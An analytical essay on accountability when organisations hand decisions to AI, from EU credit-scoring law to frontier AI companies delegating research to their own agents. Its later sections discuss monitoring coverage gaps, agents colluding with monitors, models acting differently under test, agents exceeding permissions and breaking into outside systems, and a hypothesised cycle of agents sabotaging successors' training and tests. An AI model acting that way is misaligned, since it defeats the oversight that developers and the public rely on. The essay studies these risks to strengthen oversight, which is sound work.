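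A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign each refusal. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA answered only in general terms, and argued that it only produced scores and its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the agency could deny making the decision, and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

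An officer's signature is therefore not enough if the score has effectively decided the outcome. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal of a consumer loan in almost all cases. But the judgment sets no rate of agreement above which a lender draws too strongly on a score, and a high rate would not be conclusive by itself. To show that its officers really decide, a bank would need evidence of what they considered besides the score.

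The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing whether individuals are creditworthy. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An untrained loan officer who signs off on every output would not satisfy these rules, and even a trained one may not be able to do everything Article 14 describes.

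Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two qualified people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The bank could therefore let its software decide while competent staff monitored it, as long as the bank also complied with the GDPR. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover.

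Some American states have stricter rules for particular decisions. Since July 2026 Arizona has required a health insurer's medical director to review each case individually before the insurer denies a claim as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The rule applies only to denials, so an insurer may let software approve claims without human review. It clearly forbids a director from signing a denial without reviewing the case, but, as in the lawsuit over nH Predict, it is hard to prove what a reviewer actually did. A regulator could start by checking how long directors spend on each file, since a director who denies a claim every minute is unlikely to have judged each one independently.

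In September 2026, California adopted a law against firing workers solely on an AI's decision. A rule like this does little to protect a worker if her manager can comply by clicking to confirm the system's recommendation. He may find a reason to keep her if he has to look at evidence that the system didn't supply, such as her own account of why she missed her targets.

### Ways to place responsibility

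An organisation that wants to avoid an accountability sink or a crumple zone can start by accepting liability for what its AI does. The organisation chose the system, profits from it, and can negotiate with the vendor over who pays for faults. Suppose errors in the bank's software cost ten customers $5,000 each every year, and $20,000 of extra testing would prevent half the losses. If the bank has to compensate the customers, the testing saves it $25,000 and is worth buying, but if the customers bear the losses, the testing saves the bank nothing.

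Liability works poorly when victims don't claim. If only one customer in five claimed, testing would save the bank just $5,000, and the bank would have no financial reason to pay for it. Few people would bring a claim over C$650, as Moffatt did, so regulators may need to impose penalties or let customers claim as a group. DeBardeleben adds that liability comes too late if it only establishes whom to sue. The organisation has to turn liability into limits and checks before the AI acts, and the process that proposes an action should not be the only one that approves and audits it.

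The bank can also name one manager as the software's owner. By Davies's law, she can answer for it only as far as she can change it, so she needs the authority to stop it without first persuading the people whose bonuses depend on it. Without that authority, she will take the blame for failures she could not prevent, just as a more junior employee would. She also needs the software's error rates, the complaints about it and a deputy for when she is away.

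Good records make it easier to judge whether people acted reasonably. For each decision, the bank should keep the version of the software, the information it used, its output and anything a person did in response. It should also record what its tests had shown about the software's errors, who approved its use and what warnings they received. If an officer goes against the software and the loan defaults, a record that the software was wrong about 30 per cent of similar firms would let others judge her by what she knew at the time rather than by the outcome. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. But the AI Act's minimum period for keeping a high-risk system's logs is six months, and a loan can take years to default, so the bank should keep its records for longer.

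Finally, the bank can let people appeal to someone who has the time to hear them and the power to change the outcome. It has to tell applicants that software refused them and give the main reasons, because they can't contest a mistake they don't know about. If 1,000 people are refused and 100 appeal, an officer who would have had six minutes to review each refusal could instead spend an hour on each appeal. She should also report what she finds to the software's owner. If 30 appeals succeed because the software ignored income from second jobs, the owner should correct the software and reopen the applications of people with second jobs who never appealed.

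## How AI companies hand over their own research decisions

AI companies face an unusual version of the bank's problem, because their software helps to build its replacement. Unlike a bank's loss on one misjudged loan, a mistake the software makes in judging an experiment or a safety test may affect the next model, which will then do more of the research.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) examines how far AI companies have gone in "handoff", the gradual delegation of research work, review and decisions to their own AI agents. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues wrote the paper for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that has tested monitoring systems made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Handoff would be complete if agents developed their successors without any person directing, doing, reviewing or authorising the work.

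Six months earlier, Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) had used "handoff" more narrowly, to mean people handing over significant decision-making power. Under the newer definition, a company that lets agents write its code has begun handoff even if people still make every important decision. To assess claims that handoff is advancing quickly, readers therefore need to know what companies are handing over.

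### Who does the work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged as of May 2026. By November the share was above 90 per cent, according to an Anthropic announcement that Pistillo and colleagues cite. These figures don't measure who decided what the code should do.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure that comes closer to this, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without any person. At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At AL4 ("AI leads"), it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the output.

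Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and in most of it Claude collaborated under close direction. Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that the company based the measure on internal records, including Slack messages.

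An average of 26 per cent could mean that Claude leads about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or all the tasks in a quarter of the projects. In the second case, some projects would already run with little human direction. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report each type of task separately and to identify any line of research in which AI leads every task.

OpenAI reports a different measure, which Pistillo and colleagues cite. In November 2026, its figure was 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. This doesn't measure how much the agents achieve, but it shows why their work is difficult to review. If a researcher works eight hours a day, her agents do the equivalent of about 46 hours. Even if she could check their work ten times as fast as they did it, checking everything would take her more than four and a half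 hours.

### Who reviews it

About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. According to Raj, one AI monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, and another examines the agents' activity afterwards. The second monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and other automated checks reduce these to about 50 that people review.

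The table separates the rates that the companies published from those that follow from their other figures.

| What the rate measures | Rate | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decisions that Anthropic's first monitor blocked | 0.002% | Anthropic |
| Anthropic transcripts that the second monitor flags | 0.1–0.2% | Anthropic |
| Flagged Anthropic transcripts that people review | 0.05% | Simple division of Anthropic's figures |
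| All Anthropic transcripts that people review | 0.00005–0.0001% | Apollo's inference |
| OpenAI coding-agent sessions escalated for review | 0.001–0.01% | Apollo's inference |

Anthropic has not published its total number of transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues reason that if 100,000 flags represent one or two of every 1,000 transcripts, there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Fifty reviews would then cover at most one transcript in a million. The calculation is sound if both published figures describe the same monitor and the same period, but it covers only one platform.

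These rates also count only reviews by people who look for dangerous behaviour, so they leave out engineers who read an agent's code before merging it. When Pistillo and colleagues state in their summary that people review less than 0.01 per cent of agent activity, they make human review sound rarer than their evidence shows. At the software company described earlier, people still reviewed the majority of proposed changes after AI had begun to write most of them.

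A more serious problem is that Anthropic's reviewers choose their 50 transcripts from those that a monitor has flagged. They can spot false alarms, but they can't find dangerous transcripts that the monitor missed. Pistillo and colleagues call human reviewers the last line of defence against the monitors' failures, but reviewers who see only flagged transcripts can't provide that defence.

Anthropic could also ask reviewers to read random transcripts, but this would reveal only common problems. If they read 50 a week for a year and found nothing wrong, the company could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one transcript in 870 was dangerous. With 50 million transcripts a week, there could still be more than 57,000 dangerous ones each week.

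### Who makes the decisions

Pistillo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of decision. Direction-setting means choosing research questions and the experiments that might answer them. Authorisation means approving steps that could do serious or lasting harm if wrong, such as starting an expensive training run, releasing a model or weakening the monitoring of agents.

Their summary is more alarming than their detailed discussion, stating that high-level decisions such as safety assessments and deployment "are increasingly handed off to AI agents". Later they describe decision-making as the least advanced part of handoff, and acknowledge that people still set the main research directions and control consequential go/no-go decisions.

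The detailed discussion is more convincing than the summary. The summary's claim about the handover of high-level decisions is based on the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads, but by definition a person supervises that work and approves the result. An agent that leads a task may decide which of three methods to try but have no say in whether the company releases the model.

Agents make more of the smaller decisions than they used to. Anthropic compares their progress to an employee's career. A beginner fixes a fault somebody else has described, a more experienced engineer receives a goal and works out how to reach it, and the most senior people choose which problems deserve attention. Pistillo and colleagues report that in one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and the only meaningful human role was setting the direction. The rejected papers in the experiment by Kirgis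 and colleagues are a reason to leave that role to people for now, although newer models may choose directions better.

Agents can also influence decisions that people formally make. According to Pistillo and colleagues, agents already generate material for safety tests and summarise, filter and analyse the results. If a committee reads only such a summary before deciding whether to release a model, the agents have some of the real authority. Pistillo and colleagues also cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. One can't tell how much the agent influenced them without knowing how often they would have chosen that option anyway.

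Pistillo and colleagues write that AI companies expect handoff to be complete between 2027 and 2028. But a company could build an AI able to do all its research and still require people to authorise the important steps. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI aims to have a model by March 2028 that can advance research on deep learning and alignment. This goal concerns the model's abilities and does not include letting it decide when to release its successor.

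### Why people become the bottleneck

The pressure to remove people comes partly from Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl set out in 1967 for computers that split work between processors. If human steps take a share h of the original time, and everything else becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people's decisions and reviews take 20. If AI does the other 80 days of work ten times as fast, that work takes eight days and the whole project takes 28, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the automated work took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so it could be at most five times as fast.

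The table compares this project with one in which people keep only steps that took 2 of the original 100 days.

| Speed of the automated steps | Overall speed-up if people keep 20 days | People's share of the time if they keep 20 days | Overall speed-up if people keep 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 33% | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 71% | 8.5 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 96% | 34 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 100% | 50 |

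People in the first project work no more slowly than before, but their steps take up most of its duration once everything else is faster. A manager who wants to speed it up further will therefore look at those steps first. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code.

A possible compromise, shown in the last column, is for people to stop checking routine work but continue to authorise the most important steps. The project can then still become 8.5 times as fast when the automated work is ten times as fast, compared with ten times as fast without any people. This loss of speed is relatively small at first, but grows much larger if the automated steps become 100 times as fast.

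Amdahl's law also applies to delays that people don't cause. Experiments need time on computer chips, so if a company removed its reviewers, its agents might have to wait for chips instead. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic statement that Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. But while one agent waits, the company can use its computing power for others, so the figure doesn't mean that Anthropic would work five times as fast without people.

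### Whether AI has doubled the pace of research

Until recently, Anthropic's position was that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's rate of progress. Its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, treats such a doubling as a threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research. The increase must also plausibly come from automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other resources.

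When Anthropic assessed its Claude Mythos Preview model in spring 2026, it estimated that doubling overall progress would require a gain in employees' productivity roughly ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this, with a guess that progress would double if AI made researchers' labour about five times as fast. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research in an earlier assessment, from February, partly because the company relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey.

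Later estimates were higher. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from the one for a Haiku model. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between mid-August and late October, and published its findings on 5 November.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on a benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration.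 It attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI, but considered that share very uncertain.

The estimate has other weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on research that is harder to judge. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepts that the cuts make the work harder to check, but defends them by arguing that the evidence is commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

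Anthropic has since changed its position. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company says it has met the threshold. Anthropic based this conclusion on its rate of progress and what it expects from future models rather than on what it has observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing concerns the company's overall direction and the earlier statement concerns a single model.

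Employees believe AI helps them much more than these figures indicate. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even if the answers were right, the company could be only twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, that would happen if AI made 55 per cent of the original work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged.

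METR also learned that Anthropic's researchers mainly used AI as an assistant and that people still controlled the process, though it saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own. A company's progress can therefore speed up greatly before it hands over its main decisions, which leaves the people making those decisions less time. If a safety committee had six months between model generations and the pace of progress doubles, it has three months to study an equally large change.

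### Arguments for handing over more

Speed is valuable to an AI company because its competitors are also automating their research, and an early lead may help it build better models that extend the lead. But society doesn't necessarily benefit when every company moves faster. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow their progress so that safety measures could catch up. For anyone who agrees with him, at least some of the delay from human review is not a drawback.

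The scale of the work is a stronger reason to delegate review. At five minutes per transcript, Anthropic would need more than 100,000 full-time human reviewers to read 50 million transcripts a week. Nobody is proposing to hire that many, so the company has to choose between automated review of most activity and no review of it.

Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. They estimate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to read all the text the agents produced. A computer can verify a formal proof, so nobody has to read the failed attempts to know whether the proof is correct. But it can't verify in the same way that the agents behaved safely while looking for the proof, or that a research programme is worthwhile.

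Automated review can also be more consistent than human review. A monitor doesn't get tired after a thousand transcripts, and it can check an action within seconds at any hour. However, this consistency is useful only if the monitor is accurate on the cases that matter, because an agent that discovers a type of behaviour the monitor never catches can repeat it thousands of times.

### Arguments against

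AI companies can't yet show that their agents are aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which models recognised that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. Standard tests also failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Several times in 2026, agents at leading AI companies exceeded their permissions, including by breaking into other organisations' systems.

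A supporter of delegation could reply that companies can't prove their employees are loyal either. Companies limit what each employee can do and look for misconduct, and they could treat agents similarly. This is a good reason to let agents do work whose results are easy to check and reverse. It is a weaker reason to give them broad authority over research, because thousands of agents may run on the same model and share a hidden fault, which is unlikely among thousands of employees.

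Companies may have the same difficulty when they use one AI to check another. An agent may insert a faulty change that looks harmless to a monitor trained on similar data. Pistillo and colleagues also mention that agents and monitors could collude. A company can reduce the first danger by using monitors built from different models, but as with any second approver, it has to test whether they miss the same faults.

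Errors may also pass from one model to the next. Suppose an agent writes a program to grade a new model's answers during training, and the program mistakenly rewards confidence more than accuracy. The new model learns to sound sure even when it is wrong. If it then evaluates research proposals for its successor, it may recommend confident but weak ones.

Pistillo and colleagues worry most about a deliberate version of this, which they call a misalignment cycle. A misaligned agent could influence its successor's training to give it similar goals, or sabotage the tests that would reveal them. They describe how this could happen but do not show that it has. People could interrupt the cycle by testing each generation with methods the previous one did not design.

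Even if each generation of models is fairly safe, the risk of a serious fault accumulates over generations. Suppose each new model has a 10 per cent chance of acquiring a serious fault that nobody notices. If the risks are independent, the chance of this happening at least once in five generations is about 41 per cent. If faulty models are more likely to produce faulty successors, the later risks will be higher. Faster research would also leave people less time to find a fault before the next generation arrives.

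These objections give companies a reason to be most cautious about letting agents change the training of their successors, the tests those successors must pass or the monitoring of the agents themselves, because a mistake in one of these areas can make later mistakes harder to find. The objections don't require people to check every line of code.

### Decisions that people kept

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training of its models in 2026 after finding that they had broken into Hugging Face, in the incident described earlier. People at OpenAI made this decision, and it slowed the company down.

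Software could have carried out a simple rule, such as stopping a training run whenever an agent leaves its permitted environment. But deciding how much to pause and when to restart requires somebody to weigh an uncertain danger against the downsides of delay, and the danger falls partly on people outside the company. As with the bank's cut-off, predicting failures better than OpenAI's staff would not give an AI the right to decide how much risk the public should bear.

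The pause shows that people at OpenAI were still able to stop despite competition. It doesn't show that people stop early enough, since it came after a break-in. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back. A company can keep the authority to stop and rarely use it, especially if it expects competitors to continue. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thinks a pause by one company would only change who leads, so it favours an international system that could verify a shared slowdown.

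### Measuring the handoff of review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues want an American government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to develop a standard for what companies must disclose about handing research decisions to AI. Companies could give sensitive details to the government confidentially, which would partly address McCandlish's concern that disclosure would help competitors. Independent assessors would check the disclosures.

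Outside checks seem necessary, because METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated how much the company's AI development was accelerating (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). According to Pistillo and colleagues, a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was also dropped midway through METR's assessment.

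Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies list the **non-delegable decisions** that only people may authorise. They suggest including large training runs, internal deployments and any weakening of oversight. Companies would also report every case in which an agent made such a decision anyway. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but has not said which ones.

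A list of decisions that need human approval takes little effort to write and makes violations easier to recognise, but its wording can leave gaps. For example, if people must approve any experiment that costs more than $1 million, agents could run 20 related experiments at $900,000 each and spend $18 million without asking anyone. A company would therefore also need to limit the total resources that agents can use without approval. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring this total separately.

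Pistillo and colleagues would also reserve for people, for example, the decision to shut down agents or training runs. This seems too strict. A company could let an AI monitor pause a run but require a person to restart it, just as a loan officer may be allowed to stop a loan but not approve one. A mistaken pause usually wastes some time and money, while a delay in stopping a dangerous agent could do much more harm. People should still review the pauses, because a misaligned monitor might use them to obstruct safety research.

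A second measure, the **share of planted flawed proposals that people reject**, would test whether people use the authority they keep. The company would mix these proposals with those its agents submit, much as airports test security screeners. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind for the people who review agents' activity at AI companies.

The most important decisions are rare, which makes it hard to measure precisely how often executives reject planted proposals. If they see ten in a year and reject eight, their true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 97 per cent. The company could get a more precise figure from smaller, more frequent decisions, such as requests for extra permissions, but people may examine those less carefully than a major release. It could also ask executives to judge altered versions of old proposals, but they would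 know that nothing depended on their answers.

For routine review, Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout the agents' activity and counting those that get past both monitors and people. Suppose monitors cover 98 per cent of activity and flag 90 per cent of the flaws they examine. Automated filters pass half of those flags to people, who recognise 80 per cent of the flaws they see. People then catch only about 35 per cent of all the flaws, even though the company could truthfully advertise a monitor that detects 90 per cent of the flaws it examines.

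The third measure is the **time from flag to remedy**, along with the time a monitor takes to raise the flag. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Another two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the run. Almost 90 per cent of the delay came after the review began, so a faster monitor would have made little difference. Giving the reviewer authority to pause the run immediately might have helped much more.

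Pistillo and colleagues argue that governments could treat a longer response time as a sign that reviewers are overwhelmed. They calculate that 5,000 flags would take years to clear at 50 reviews a week. But Anthropic's monitor already raises about 100,000 flags a week, and automated checks remove nearly all of them before people review any. Clearing the 5,000 flags would take years only if they all needed human review and the company added no reviewers during the emergency. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that it might add some.

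Response times also exclude anything that nobody flags. A company could improve its average by raising fewer flags or closing them after a quick glance, so regulators would also need to see the share of planted flaws that the company misses. They should look at the slowest cases too. If a company resolves 99 incidents in ten minutes each and the hundredth takes a week, its average is under two hours, but the agent in that last case has had a week to act.
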